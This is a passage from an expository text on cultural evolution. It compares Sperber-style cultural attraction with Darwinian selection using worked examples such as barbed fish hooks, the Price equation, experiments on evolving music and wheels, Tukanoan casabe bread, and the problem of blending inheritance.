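The mix stays there because the two flows balance. If *r* is the number of "day-ta" for each "dar-ta", its next value is (4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 0.1*r*). Setting this equal to *r* gives 5*r* + 0.1*r*² = 4 + 5*r*. The 5*r* terms cancel, leaving *r*² = 40, so *r* is about 6.3. Both forms produce their own kind equally well, so the final mix depends only on how often each produces the other.

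In the matrix for ordinary selection, each A adds 4 As, each B adds 5 Bs, and each adds only 0.001 of the other type, like a rare mutation. B wins because it is better at producing its own kind. From an equal start, it reaches 90 percent in ten steps and eventually settles at about 99.9 percent. If both 0.001 values were zero, the formula would match the one for barbed and plain hooks. This is the sense in which Claidière and colleagues call selection a special case of attraction.

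The pronunciations of "data" may still form a Darwinian population. Each "dar-ta" leads to nine new utterances, of which 56 percent are also "dar-ta". Each "day-ta" leads to 5.1, of which 98 percent are also "day-ta". The minimal concept requires only that members of a population vary, leave different numbers of offspring and tend to have offspring like themselves. The pronunciations meet these requirements if the new utterances count as offspring. "Dar-ta" has more offspring but loses to "day-ta" because so many of its offspring are "day-ta". A collection can therefore be a Darwinian population even if selection does not explain which type prevails.

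By contrast, if every student corrects the lecturer's misspelling, notes based on the wrong spelling are just as accurate as notes based on the right one. Heredity is zero, so selection between the two spellings cannot begin. Rebuilding therefore rules out a Darwinian population only when it removes every trace of what the learner started from. In a matrix, this happens when all the rows have the same proportions.

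Some of the causes in a matrix are not parents. In another example from Claidière and colleagues, each supporter of either of two political parties adds one supporter of that party and 0.1 supporters of the other, because some citizens vote for the other party in protest. The parties end up with equal support, whatever they started with. But a protest vote is not the offspring of the vote that provoked it. Anyone who uses a matrix to look for Darwinian populations must therefore first decide which of its numbers represent reproduction.

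### Remembered tales and spoken tales

An oral folktale exists both in people's memories and in performances. Claidière and colleagues suppose that each person who remembers a tale tells it to six listeners, and that a listener must hear it about five times to remember it properly. A remembered version therefore adds six tellings, and a telling adds 0.2 of a remembered version. The cells for memories producing memories and tellings producing tellings are both zero, because neither happens directly.

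Some memeticists treat the remembered version of a tale as the individual that reproduces and the telling as its outward effect, much as a body is an effect of genes. Claidière and colleagues object that both play equally powerful causal roles, and that nothing like a germline connects one person's memory to another's. They allow that one can choose either type and treat the other as part of the way it reproduces. The growth rate is the same either way, since 6 × 0.2 is 1.2, so the number of copies grows by a fifth in each full cycle. The alternation between memory and telling does not prevent selection either. They mention retroviruses, whose genes also alternate between two forms, as a distant parallel.

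A harder problem is whether differences between versions of a tale survive being heard, remembered and retold. A listener combines several tellings into one memory and later builds a new performance from it, with no fixed text to recite. To find out whether the tale has heredity, a researcher would have to check whether people's versions resemble the ones they heard more than they resemble other versions in circulation.

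The answer also depends on how finely one describes the tale. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, point out that nearly every retelling of *Cinderella* preserves the story of a mistreated girl who marries a prince, although tellers often change the sentences. The same retelling can therefore look like faithful copying at the level of the plot and like rebuilding at the level of the sentences. Acerbi and Mesoudi recommend choosing the unit to suit the question, as biologists do with the gene. But if every version contains the girl and the prince, a description at that level leaves no variation for selection to act on. Studying selection requires a level at which versions differ and the differences are passed on, such as whether the coach was once a pumpkin.

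Attraction and selection may also each explain part of a cultural variant's success. Acerbi and Mesoudi suggest that stories about the undead do well because the undead break just enough of our expectations to be memorable. But this applies to ghosts and zombies too, so selection is needed to explain why Dracula in particular is popular.

### Whether attraction is only biased mutation

Selectionists can reply that their models can already include all this. If learners tend to change things in one direction, the modeller can add a mutation rate biased in that direction. Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that attraction, in the narrow sense of learners transforming what they receive, is the same as what Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had long called guided variation.

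*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) presents a model of this kind. Everyone has a trait with a value between 0 and 100, and the population starts near 10. Each newcomer copies either the person with the highest value or someone at random, then changes the copied value by a random amount, which may be biased upwards. Selection, or copying the highest value, drives the population to 100, but so does the upward bias when people copy at random. A steady rise in a trait is therefore not evidence for one process over the other. However, selection works faster in larger populations because there is more variation to choose from, while the upward bias works at the same speed in a population of any size.

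The "data" matrix can be translated into these terms too. "Dar-ta" has nine offspring and a mutation rate of 44 percent, and "day-ta" has 5.1 offspring and a rate of 2 percent. The same translation works for any matrix without negative numbers, so the matrices alone do not show that culture needs a new kind of model.

The translation can still be a poor explanation. In *Cultural selection* (2024), the philosopher Tim Lewens imagines that Shy Simon invents an excellent gadget which nobody notices, while Outgoing Oswald shows everyone a bad one. People look at Oswald's gadget, decide they can do better, and build something just like Simon's, because the design is intuitive, cheap and useful. Simon's gadget played no part in this, so the new ones are not its offspring. If they are the offspring of Oswald's gadget, the model has intense selection for a design that nobody likes and an enormous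 mutation rate. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain why so many people independently arrived at the good design.

Morin also objects that guided variation assigns change to individual learning and preservation to imitation, when a single process may do both. Many of the errors in medieval manuscripts began as copyists' attempts to correct the text. The same kind of guesswork removed old errors when the copyist guessed well. This is a good reason not to treat accuracy as a fixed property of copyists. It is a weaker objection to mutation models in general, because a modeller can make the mutation rate depend on the form, so that the photocopier has a high rate for a grey page and none for a black one.

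Researchers also dispute whether selection or attraction determines the outcome. Henrich and Boyd found that when two attractors are strong, even a slight preference among learners determines which one the population reaches. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that this result relies on treating attraction as deterministic. Acerbi and Mesoudi explain the dispute using beliefs about the moon, on a scale from 0 (it has intentions) to 1 (it is a big rock). The two extremes are the attractors, because mixed views are less coherent. In Henrich and Boyd's model, learners also prefer to copy one of the extremes. Suppose instead that people most admire a mixed view, at 0.6. Learners copy those near 0.6 but rebuild the idea as something closer to 1, and the population ends up at 1. Selection determines which attractor the population reaches, but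 does not keep it at the view people admire. And if attraction is only a tendency, some learners will cross from one side to the other, so the outcome depends on the strength of both forces. Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's reply more convincing, but think that only evidence can show how strong each force is in real cases.

### What minds make easy and what selection makes common

Lewens proposes to combine the two approaches by analogy with evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how an organism's growth makes some variations more likely than others. A mutation can change a body only by changing how it develops, and development amplifies some changes and dampens others. Biologists treat this as compatible with selection, because development affects which variants appear and selection affects which of them spread. Lewens gives cultural attraction the same role as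 development. Human muscles and the properties of stone, for instance, make some changes to a stone tool much easier than others.

This requires a narrower definition of attraction than that of Claidière and colleagues, who call any type an attractor if its relative frequency tends to increase. Lewens objects that such a definition covers everything that could help a cultural trait spread, including the fame of the people who have it. The narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes learners changing what they receive from learners choosing whom or what to copy.

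Recent work has not settled the terminology. Claidière and Sperber suggested in 2024 that the two approaches might be unified by treating faithful copying as a limiting case of attraction, in which departures from a form are too rare to threaten its stability but still supply new variants for selection. Smaldino (2026), in *The Varieties of Cultural Selection*, instead classifies cultural attraction as a form of "transformative selection". Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, uses the vocabulary of both selection and attraction for complex traditions that societies reliably develop in similar forms. The choice of label does not affect which things reproduce. When a student corrects a spelling, the correct form has not left more copies than a rival, so calling the correction "selection" does not make the spellings a Darwinian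 population.

The analogy with development is also limited, because biased growth usually leaves the genes intact for the next generation to inherit, while rebuilding can erase what was inherited, as it does in the student's case. Attraction therefore affects both how much variation there is and how much of it lasts. Lewens's division of labour works best where there are several attractors or a single weak one.

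Attraction can still help a design improve. Lewens imagines two ship's compasses, where the better one is also easier to understand. People who see it can work out how to make it without copying each step, so it becomes common. If an even better compass is easier to discover from this one than from the worse one, many more people might now discover it. Notched hooks became likely in the same way. But each maker may have drawn on many compasses, so no particular one is the parent. Improvements can then accumulate roughly as they do under selection, although nobody can count a compass's offspring.

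Lewens acknowledges that a better design may well be harder to understand, in which case attraction and selection conflict. Mesoudi models this with one intuitive but useless medical treatment, such as bloodletting, and three lines of increasingly effective treatments. Each line has five steps that people must learn in order. With attraction alone, every group settles on the useless treatment. With selection alone, each group reaches the last step of a line, often a different line from other groups, and a little migration brings them all to the best one. When both forces act together, a group learns several steps of an effective treatment, keeps them for a while, and then returns to bloodletting.

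## Directed variation and how to separate it from selection

Unlike learners who slip back into bloodletting without meaning to, inventors change things on purpose to make them work better. A carver who needs a stronger hook doesn't cut bone at random and wait to see what catches fish. Lewens makes the same point about kayaks, whose builders don't combine skin, bone, wood and leaves at random. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have therefore objected that tools may be well designed because of how new versions arise, not because of which versions people copy.

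Selection doesn't require random variation, so hooks can still form a Darwinian population. The objection instead challenges selection's role in explaining why the hooks are good.

The bait notch shows how large that threat can be. When notches arose only by accident, one became likely only after selection had multiplied the barbed hooks. Suppose instead that carvers want somewhere to tie the bait, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The chance of at least one notch among the first 60 copies is then over 99 percent instead of 6 percent, so making more hooks barely raises it. Selection then explains little about why anyone came up with the notch, though it can still explain how the notch spreads.

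A well-informed inventor may not need many copies of a design to improve on it. In 1862 Philipp Reis demonstrated an early telephone in Germany. Thirteen years later Edison received a translated report on it from Western Union and quickly sketched several alternatives, one of which used a component from his earlier work. Lewens accepts this as descent with modification, since Edison built on earlier designs, but a better telephone became likely without anyone first making hundreds of Reis's.

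### Undirected, random and guided changes

Mutations are undirected, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to happen because it would be useful. Biologists often call them random, which is a little misleading because some mutations are much more common than others. A loaded die is also undirected if it lands on six just as often when the player needs a two. A carver whose knife always slips to the left produces lopsided hooks, but the slips are still undirected. A carver who tosses a coin to choose between two promising designs produces directed variation, even though the choice is partly random, because the carver has already ruled out the hopeless designs.

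Boyd and Richerson's term for the cultural process is guided variation, which means changes that learners deliberately or systematically make to what they have learned before passing it on. Suppose the best barb for a certain fish is 8 millimetres long and everyone in a village makes barbs of 4. Each new carver learns the usual length, tests a few others, and closes a fraction *a* of the gap between the inherited length *x* and the best length *H*:

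*x*′ = *x* + *a*(*H* − *x*)

If *a* is a quarter, the barbs are 5 millimetres long after one round and 5.75 after two. After ten, they are within a quarter of a millimetre of the best length, although no hook has left more copies than any other. Unlike selection, this process also works when all the hooks in the village are identical.

People often call this kind of change Lamarckian. Nettle points out that the label covers two ideas. The better-known one is that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. The other is that organisms change in response to a felt need, so the changes already tend in a useful direction. Guided variation can combine the two, as when carvers improve their hooks and then teach the improved version.

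Acquired changes can be inherited, however, without tending to be improvements. *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance* describes an experiment with a piece of music stored as DNA. The researchers played the music in a noisy room, recorded it, and wrote the result back into the score, mistakes included. The score inherited changes that the performance had acquired, but the noise had no tendency to improve the tune. In each of four rounds, thirteen volunteers chose their favourite, or the one they disliked least, from five versions, and only the winner went into the next round. Selection worked on these acquired changes just as it would on mutations. Only change in a useful direction competes with selection as an explanation of good design.

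### Whether invention is blind selection in the mind

The psychologist Donald Campbell tried to show that directed variation itself comes from selection, so the two are not competing explanations. He called a process of blind variation and selective retention "fundamental to all inductive achievements". The process requires a way of producing variants, a consistent way of choosing among them, and a way of keeping or spreading the ones chosen. On this view, a carver who seems to go straight to a good design has already imagined and rejected many others.

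The carver also never imagines a hook made of leaves. Campbell's answer was that rules of thumb such as "leaves are too weak" are shortcuts that people could have acquired only through earlier blind trials. As Lewens puts it, selection has moved into the background of the explanation.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner has criticised this approach for confusing undirected guesses with unjustified ones. A guess is unjustified if nobody yet knows whether it will work. It is undirected only if the guesser's knowledge made good guesses no more likely than bad ones. Inventors often fail, so many of their guesses are unjustified, but their failures don't show that the guesses are undirected.

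Tracing an inventor's knowledge back to blind trials long ago does little to show that the invention itself was blind. If someone's grandparents found a path through a marsh by trial and error, their search explains why there is a path. But a person who follows it today isn't searching blindly, and gets across because they know the way.

Campbell's claim about inventors' minds, even if true, would not settle whether hooks evolve by selection. Lewens notes that one can accept Campbell's principle and still give cultural selection almost no role, because all the selecting might happen in the heads of clever people. Such selecting, like other trial-and-error learning, involves no reproduction.

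### The Price equation

George Price's equation, published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between copies and their models:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is the value of a trait in one design, such as the length of its barb, and z̄ is the average over all designs. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next, w is the number of copies a design leaves, and w̄ is the average of w.

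The first term measures selection. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if designs with higher values of z leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such relationship.

The second term measures transmission bias, the average difference between descendants and what they were derived from. Δz is the average difference between a design's copies and the design itself. Multiplying by w gives more weight to designs with more copies, and E is the average over all designs.

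Suppose a village has three hook designs, with barbs of 2, 4 and 6 millimetres. The design with the longest barb is the most popular, but long barbs are hard to carve, and every copier makes the barb 1.5 millimetres shorter than the one being copied.

| Barb of the model (z) | Number of copies (w) | Change in each copy (Δz) | Barb of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
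| 6 | 4 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

The average barb length is 4 millimetres and the average number of copies is 2. The average of w × z is (2 + 4 + 24) / 3, or 10, so the covariance is 10 − 8 = 2. Dividing by w̄ gives a selection term of 1. The average of w × Δz is (−1.5 − 1.5 − 6) / 3, or −3, and dividing by w̄ gives a transmission term of −1.5. The average barb length therefore changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 millimetres, to 3.5. The barbs of the six copies add up to 21 millimetres, which gives the same average. The villagers copied the longest barb most, but a visitor who measured only the averages might think they had come to prefer short ones.

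The weighting matters when some designs are harder to copy than others. If carvers spoil only the copies of the longest hook, the transmission term is −1, which cancels the gain from selection. If they spoil only the copy of the shortest hook, the term is −0.25, because that hook accounts for only one of the six copies.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything. Next year the villagers might prefer short barbs or own better knives, and researchers would have to measure both terms again. They would also need a record of who copied which hook. But Nettle explains that they can use the equation to tell whether a change that has already happened was due to selection.

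Transmission bias doesn't show whether anyone was trying to improve the hooks. The copiers in the example had a consistent bias, but in the wrong direction. In one of Lewens's examples, young deer all run faster than their parents because there is more food. This is also transmission bias, although no deer was trying to get faster.

Guided variation can also leave the transmission term at zero. Suppose the best barb is 4 millimetres and all three designs leave the same number of copies. Carvers who learn from the 2-millimetre hook lengthen the barb to 3, and those who learn from the 6-millimetre hook shorten it to 5. Every change is an improvement, but the changes cancel, so the average stays at 4. To detect the improvement, a researcher would have to measure a different trait, such as how many fish each hook catches.

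### One trend with three causes

In genetics, the second term, transmission bias, is usually close to zero because cells copy DNA accurately, whatever it codes for, and mutations are undirected. Biologists who see a steady trend towards better design can therefore usually assume that selection caused it. Nettle simulated a tradition of singers to show why the same assumption is unsafe for culture.

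The simulated trait was the entropy of each singer's style, roughly how hard it is to guess the next note. Songs with low entropy are repetitive and easy to learn. Each simulation ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, and every new singer learned from five members of the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred singers with simple songs and reproduced the average of what they heard without bias. In another, they learned from singers chosen at random but forgot some details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs but simplified what they learned so much that the preference didn't alter the direction of change.

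Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the curves look almost identical. Selection caused the trend in the first version, played no part in the second, and worked against it in the third. As in Mesoudi's model, the trend alone does not identify its cause, and Nettle adds that selection may be opposing the trend throughout.

Darwin may have mistaken directed variation for selection in the history of words. Lewens quotes a passage that Darwin cited with approval, in which the linguist Max Müller says that shorter and easier forms are constantly "gaining the upper hand". Short forms may spread because people who hear both versions adopt the short one. But speakers who have heard only the long one may shorten it themselves. A list of words from successive centuries would look the same either way.

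### Listeners who choose and drummers who change

Experiments can separate the causes by removing one of them. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) removed the composers by writing a program that kept a population of short audio loops, combined them in pairs and introduced random mutations. People rated the loops online, and the highest-rated ones became the parents of new loops. According to *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), the team already knew the program could make good music for a single user and wanted to see whether it would work with a crowd.

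Over 2,513 generations, the ratings of 6,931 people turned the loops into recognisable music with pleasant chords and rhythms. The loops are about as clear a case of a Darwinian population as one could ask for in culture. They had known parents and varying numbers of offspring, and the changes between generations were undirected because the program made them without regard to what people liked.

Progress later slowed, and MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation to show that this was mostly because the loops were passing on their qualities less faithfully, not because listeners had stopped choosing. Nettle describes the design as free of transmission bias, and the program did not favor any sound over another. But a random change usually makes a good tune worse, though it might do little harm to noise, so undirected changes can still lower the average quality.

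In *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) objected that the result depended on the program's assumption that changes between generations are rare and undirected. Real musicians alter tunes often and in consistent ways. Claidière and colleagues compared the music to an experiment in which people learned artificial languages from one another. Without any selection, the languages came to share basic properties with real ones.

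Ravignani and colleagues instead ran an experiment in which nobody chose between variants. Each participant listened to a set of drum patterns and tried to reproduce them, and the next participant heard the result. According to *Music Evolution in the Laboratory*, the chains began with 32 random patterns and ran for eight generations. Every performance had exactly one successor, so w was the same for all of them and the selection term was zero. *Why Do Durations in Musical Rhythms Conform to Small Integer Ratios?* reports that the last participants nonetheless produced rhythms in which the lengths of the gaps between drumbeats formed simple ratios. For example, one gap might be twice as long as another, as in much of the world's music.

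The drummers were trying to copy exactly but shared a tendency to hear or play rhythms as simpler than they were, so their changes weren't directed improvements. *Cortico-striatal network architecture shapes rhythmic biases in music* measured this tendency in a single step, by asking people to tap back sequences with random timing. Their versions had more even gaps and more ratios of 2:1 and 3:1, though some people simplified more than others. Melodies behave similarly. *Melodic Universals Emerge or Are Sustained Through Cultural Evolution* (Verhoef and Ravignani, 2021) examined tunes that people learned on a slide whistle and passed along a chain, and found some evidence for most of the seven common melodic features it looked for.

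These experiments show that either cause alone can turn noise into something like music. They can't show which matters more outside the laboratory, because each experiment blocks one of the causes. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* sensibly takes them together as a reason to study both the people who make music and those who listen to it.

A better approach is to measure selection and transmission bias in the same setting, as Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas did with disgusting stories. Nettle reports that they measured selection by recording which stories people chose to read, and transmission bias by recording how a story changed when someone retold it. Both favoured disgust, so someone who saw only the final stories could tell that they were getting more disgusting but not how much each process contributed.

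### Faster wheels without better theories

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues studied people who, unlike drummers copying a rhythm, were trying to solve a practical problem. Participants had to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They formed chains of five and had five attempts each. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each.

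The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants did not get better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In another version of the experiment, people could also pass on a theory of how the wheel worked. The theories were mostly incomplete, and they made the next person more likely to concentrate on one aspect of the problem and ignore the rest. The wheels ended up no faster than in the version without theories.

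People can direct their changes without understanding why they work, so this result does not prove that technology can evolve blindly. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, concludes that improvement does not require an accurate causal understanding, only selective copying of successful solutions. But someone who moves a weight inwards, sees the wheel speed up and moves it in a little further is following feedback, much like a carver testing barbs.

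Each participant in the chains had one successor, as in the drumming experiment, so there was no selection if people are the population. All the improvement came from the difference between what a person received and what that person passed on, which counts as transmission in the Price equation. If the population is instead arrangements of weights, and each attempt is treated as the offspring of an earlier one, then a fast arrangement that prompts several new attempts has several offspring, and selection might have a role. The experiment is good evidence that improvement doesn't require correct theories, but much weaker evidence that cultural selection took their place.

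Other researchers have questioned even the first conclusion. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that another study using the same set-up found that people who understood the technology improved it more. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* argues that the participants partly understood the wheel, because they had learned some physics at school and could form ideas about it. It adds that adjusting a wheel in a laboratory is a poor model of making a bow and hunting with it.

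In the most interesting reply, *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it when the original materials run out or the tool has a new job to do. This is compatible with the experiment, in which the track and the task stayed the same. It suggests that understanding matters more for moving a design to a new setting than for fine-tuning it in an old one.

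### Two days' wait for a loaf of bread

The best-known case for blind improvement outside the laboratory is casabe, a bread that Tukanoan people in northwestern Amazonia make from manioc roots. The varieties they prefer contain large amounts of chemicals that release cyanide. Drawing on fieldwork by the anthropologist Darna Dufour, Lewens describes how the women peel, wash and grate the roots, then rinse and squeeze the mash to separate the fibre from the starch. They boil the liquid at once to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre to stand for up to two days before combining and baking them.

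Waiting 48 hours before baking reduces the poisonous chemicals left in casabe from 7.6 percent of the original amount to 3.2 percent. Henrich argues that nobody could have worked this out, because the bitter taste disappears early in the process and the illness caused by small doses of cyanide takes years to develop. When Dufour asked the women why they grew such poisonous varieties, they said their mothers and grandmothers had done so. Henrich concludes that the technique came from a long process of copying successful, prestigious and healthy people, and that none of its users understood why it worked.

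Lewens agrees that the women learn from their mothers and that the technique accumulated over generations, but doubts that this explains how the wait began. If waiting had no noticeable benefit, the first person to try it would have had no reason to repeat it, let alone for the years needed to improve their health. Even then, an accident or another disease might have hidden the benefit. A neighbour who noticed an unusually healthy woman would have had to guess that the cause was her bread rather than how she walked or wore her hair.

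Another difficulty is that after 24 hours the bread still contains 7.4 percent of the chemicals, hardly less than with no wait. A family that began leaving the mash overnight would have gained almost nothing. If only health mattered, people would have had to jump straight to a two-day wait, so it doesn't look as if selection could have produced this stage in small steps.

Lewens proposes that women began letting the mash sit before baking because they liked the bread it made, building on a taste for fermented food that may be older than our species. Tukanoan people told Dufour that waiting gives casabe a sourdough flavour and an open texture, while bread baked straight away is thin. They share bread at communal meals, know who bakes well, and take pride in the result. One woman also said that fresh mash could kill chickens, so at least some people knew that storage made it safer.

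If this is right, the change was directed towards flavour but undirected with respect to cyanide. Nobody had to understand the poison for the bread to become safer, which preserves much of Henrich's point. But people were not copying blindly, since they could taste what they were choosing. We also can't tell from this case how much selection there was. Bakers who waited might have attracted more imitators, or many women might have discovered for themselves that old mash makes better bread. Either would have made the wait common, and no one recorded who learned from whom.

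### Whether the two terms can be separated

Such a record would be enough to use the Price equation, but Lewens doubts that the result would always make sense. Suppose that famous bakers with many followers invent a technique for light cakes, while obscure bakers with few followers invent one for heavy cakes. Every follower ends up using the same technique as their hero, so cakes become lighter on average. The followers may have copied each step from videos. Or perhaps good bakers admire other good bakers, and the famous bakers' followers were skilled enough to work out the light technique for themselves. The transmission term is zero in both cases, so the equation attributes the whole change to selection, even if the change was mostly due to the followers' own skill.

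Researchers could tell these apart by assigning heroes to followers at random. People who copy would make whatever cake their hero made, while skilled bakers who needed only a little encouragement would go on making light ones. The same test of heredity distinguishes carvers who copy a hook from carvers who would have made a barb anyway. Selection and transmission can therefore be separated in this example, but resemblance between a follower and a hero is not enough to do it.

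A harder problem is deciding what counts as offspring. Price thought of selection very broadly, and one of his examples was Musorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, which turns 11 of the roughly 400 works in an exhibition into music. One can count how many bars of music each picture produced without asking whether the music resembles it, just as biologists can count an animal's young before checking whether they resemble their parent. Price's equation depends on keeping the number of offspring separate from their resemblance to the parent.

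In culture, selection and transmission bias are often hard to tell apart. Lewens imagines someone who behaves so shockingly that everybody who sees it does the opposite. If the onlookers count as this person's cultural offspring, then a trait that everybody avoids has very high fitness. The only reason not to count them is that they don't resemble the person, but then fitness depends partly on resemblance and can't be used to separate selection from transmission bias.

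This is a serious problem for loose influence, such as inspiration, rivalry or disgust. It is much less serious where people or machines copy particular things and leave a trace, as with the audio loops, whose parents the program selected. Lewens allows both a looser use of "cultural fitness" and a strict use limited to cases where one can count offspring independently.

Models of cultural selection can include directed variation, just as they can include attraction, and the Price equation does not require its second term to be zero. Nettle accepts this but argues that a definition of "Darwinian" broad enough to cover any mixture of the two terms would also cover Lamarck's theory, which explained good design by changes that tend in a useful direction. Nettle would reserve the word for cases in which selection has a prominent role in producing the design.

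How much selection can explain depends largely on how much one inventor can achieve alone. Houkes defends the selection of cultural items on the grounds that individual inventiveness is limited. Small changes to an arrowhead, whether deliberate or accidental, may accumulate over generations into something no single maker could have devised. A person might learn to ride a bicycle without help, but could not invent one from nothing, because it has too many parts and draws on too much earlier knowledge.

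Houkes also finds that the models meant to support this argument don't match it. In Henrich's model of the Tasmanians, as in the example of carvers who copy the best carver among them, each learner has some chance, however small, of reaching any level of skill in a single attempt. The model therefore leaves out the limit on individual invention that was supposed to make selection necessary.

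## Blending inheritance

Each learner in Henrich's model imitates one person, the best carver in the village. A more cautious learner might study five hooks and make one with a barb of average length. If everybody does this, the barbs soon become nearly identical, leaving little variation for selection to act on. This is blending inheritance, in which an offspring's trait is the average of its parents' traits. Darwin faced this problem long before anyone raised it about culture.

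### Jenkin's burrowing hare

In *The Origin of Species*, an 1867 review of Darwin's book of the same name, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin accepted that selection could improve traits that vary in every individual. About half of all hares have longer legs than average, so if speed matters, hares will get faster. But a new trait, such as a burrowing habit, has to begin with a rare exception, which Jenkin called a "sport".

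Suppose a species produces a million young, of which ten thousand survive, and one of the million has twice the usual chance of surviving. Its chance is still only one in fifty. If it survives, it mates with an ordinary animal, and their hundred young each have half its advantage. One or two of these survive and mate with ordinary animals, and their young have a quarter of the advantage. The advantage keeps halving with each generation and is soon too small to matter.

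Jenkin conceded that if all the descendants kept the full advantage, they would soon replace the old species. But he thought this could not be the general rule, because an animal might then have to be big like its father and small like its mother. According to Morris (1994), Darwin considered Jenkin's review the most valuable criticism he had read of the book.

### Why the variance halves

Darwin himself had seen part of the problem, calling free crossing a "great agent in producing uniformity" in notes from 1842. The statistician Ronald Fisher quotes these notes in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the first chapter of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), and calculates how quickly this uniformity would arise. He measures variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

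If half the hooks in a large village have 2-millimetre barbs and half have 10-millimetre barbs, the mean length is 6 millimetres. Every barb differs from the mean by 4 millimetres, so the variance is 4², or 16. If each new barb is the average of two old ones picked at random, a quarter of the new barbs are 2 millimetres long, half are 6 and a quarter are 10, so the variance falls to 8. Another round of averaging reduces it to 4, and the next to 2.

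The same thing happens whatever the starting lengths. If the two parents differ from the mean by x and y, their offspring differs from it by (x + y)/2. The square of this is

(x² + 2xy + y²) / 4

The averages of x² and y² both equal the variance, V. If the pairs form at random, the average of xy is zero because the positive and negative products cancel, which leaves 2V/4, or V/2.

After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original variance remains. To keep the variance constant, mutation would have to replace half of it each generation, so nearly every individual would have to be a mutant in many of its traits. Selection would also have to act on a new variation almost immediately, before it faded.

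Counting the types in a population would not reveal the variation lost through blending. In *Using False Models to Elaborate Constraints on Processes*, Wimsatt (2002) imagines repeatedly mixing pairs of beakers, some containing red water and some clear. The two original colours become three shades, then five, then nine, but more and more of the beakers are close to the same pink.

Genes solve the problem because they don't mix. An animal has two copies of most genes and passes on one, unchanged, to each of its young. Suppose hooks had such genes, and that one "long" copy and one "short" copy together produced a 6-millimetre barb. The first round would look exactly like blending, with a variance of 8. But two 6-millimetre hooks could then have offspring with barbs of 2 or 10 millimetres as well as 6. A quarter of the barbs would still be 2 millimetres, half would be 6 and a quarter would be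 10, so the variance would stay at 8.

More generally, if the two versions of a gene have shares p and q, random mating produces the three combinations in the proportions p², 2pq and q² in every generation. Chance still removes some variation, but Fisher calculated that halving the variance takes about 1.4 generations per breeding individual, or about 1.4 million generations in a breeding population of a million.

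### Five models and a supply of mistakes

Cultural variants often seem to blend. *Model 8*, a tutorial on simulating cultural change, gives the example of someone who grows up in Britain, moves to the United States and ends up with an accent in between. Blending reduces variation, and the loss is greater because people can learn from more than two sources. If each learner gives equal weight to n independently chosen people, a variance of V falls to V/n after one round of learning. With five people to learn from, a variance of 16 falls to 3.2 after one round and 0.64 after two. In the tutorial's simulation of 1,000 people, everyone ends up with exactly the same value.

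Culture hasn't become uniform. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith (2020), in *Cultural Inheritance in Generalized Darwinism*, quote Mesoudi's count of 7.7 million patents, 10,000 religions and 6,800 languages. So averaging can't be the only process, but these totals don't show whether it is common within a single village.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson answered the objection in 1985. Blending was a problem for Darwin because genetic mutations are too rare to replace the variation that averaging destroys, but people make mistakes and changes all the time when they learn from each other. Boyd and Richerson's answer did not require discrete memes. Henrich and Boyd point out that half of the 38 models in the 1985 book use continuously varying traits and allow any amount of copying error.

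Suppose that after learners have averaged their n models, new changes add an amount of variance U. The variance in the next round is then

V′ = V/n + U

It stops changing when V′ equals V. Substituting V for V′ gives V − V/n = U, and therefore

V = Un / (n − 1)

When each learner averages two models, the variance settles at 2U, where U is the new variance added in each round. If U is 2, a village's variance falls from 16 to 10, 7 and 5.5, and eventually settles at 4. With five models, it settles at 2.5. Once the variance has settled, half of it is new in each round with two models, and four fifths with five. Selection therefore has plenty of variation to act on, but little of it is old.

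The formula assumes a large population without selection, in which learners choose their models at random and weight them equally. It also assumes that new changes are unrelated to what people have learned and add the same variance each time.

The amount of variance maintained also depends on when mistakes occur. In Boyd and Richerson's version, learners misjudge each model separately before averaging, so the averaging shrinks the errors as well. If E is the variance of the errors in judging each model, then V′ = (V + E)/n, which is the earlier formula with U equal to E/n, and the variance settles at E/(n − 1). The tutorial's simulation with five models and an E of 0.5 gave about 0.124, close to the predicted 0.125. A carver whose knife slips after the averaging adds the whole error to the new hook. With five models, an error variance of 2 would maintain a variance of 0.5 if people misjudged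 the hooks they saw, but 2.5 if they slipped while carving their own.

Averaging can even help to preserve a tradition. Suppose every carver in a large region starts with the same barb length and copies one hook each time, with a typical error of half a millimetre. The errors accumulate, and after 100 rounds a typical barb is 5 millimetres away from the average. If carvers instead average five hooks, judging each with the same typical error, the typical distance never exceeds a quarter of a millimetre. Richerson and Boyd, whom Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith quote, suggest that blending might therefore be an advantage when copying is very inaccurate. Averaging does not correct errors that everyone shares, so if all carvers see barbs as shorter than they are, the average will also be too short. It also dilutes a lucky improvement as it would any other copying error.

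### Learning from similar people

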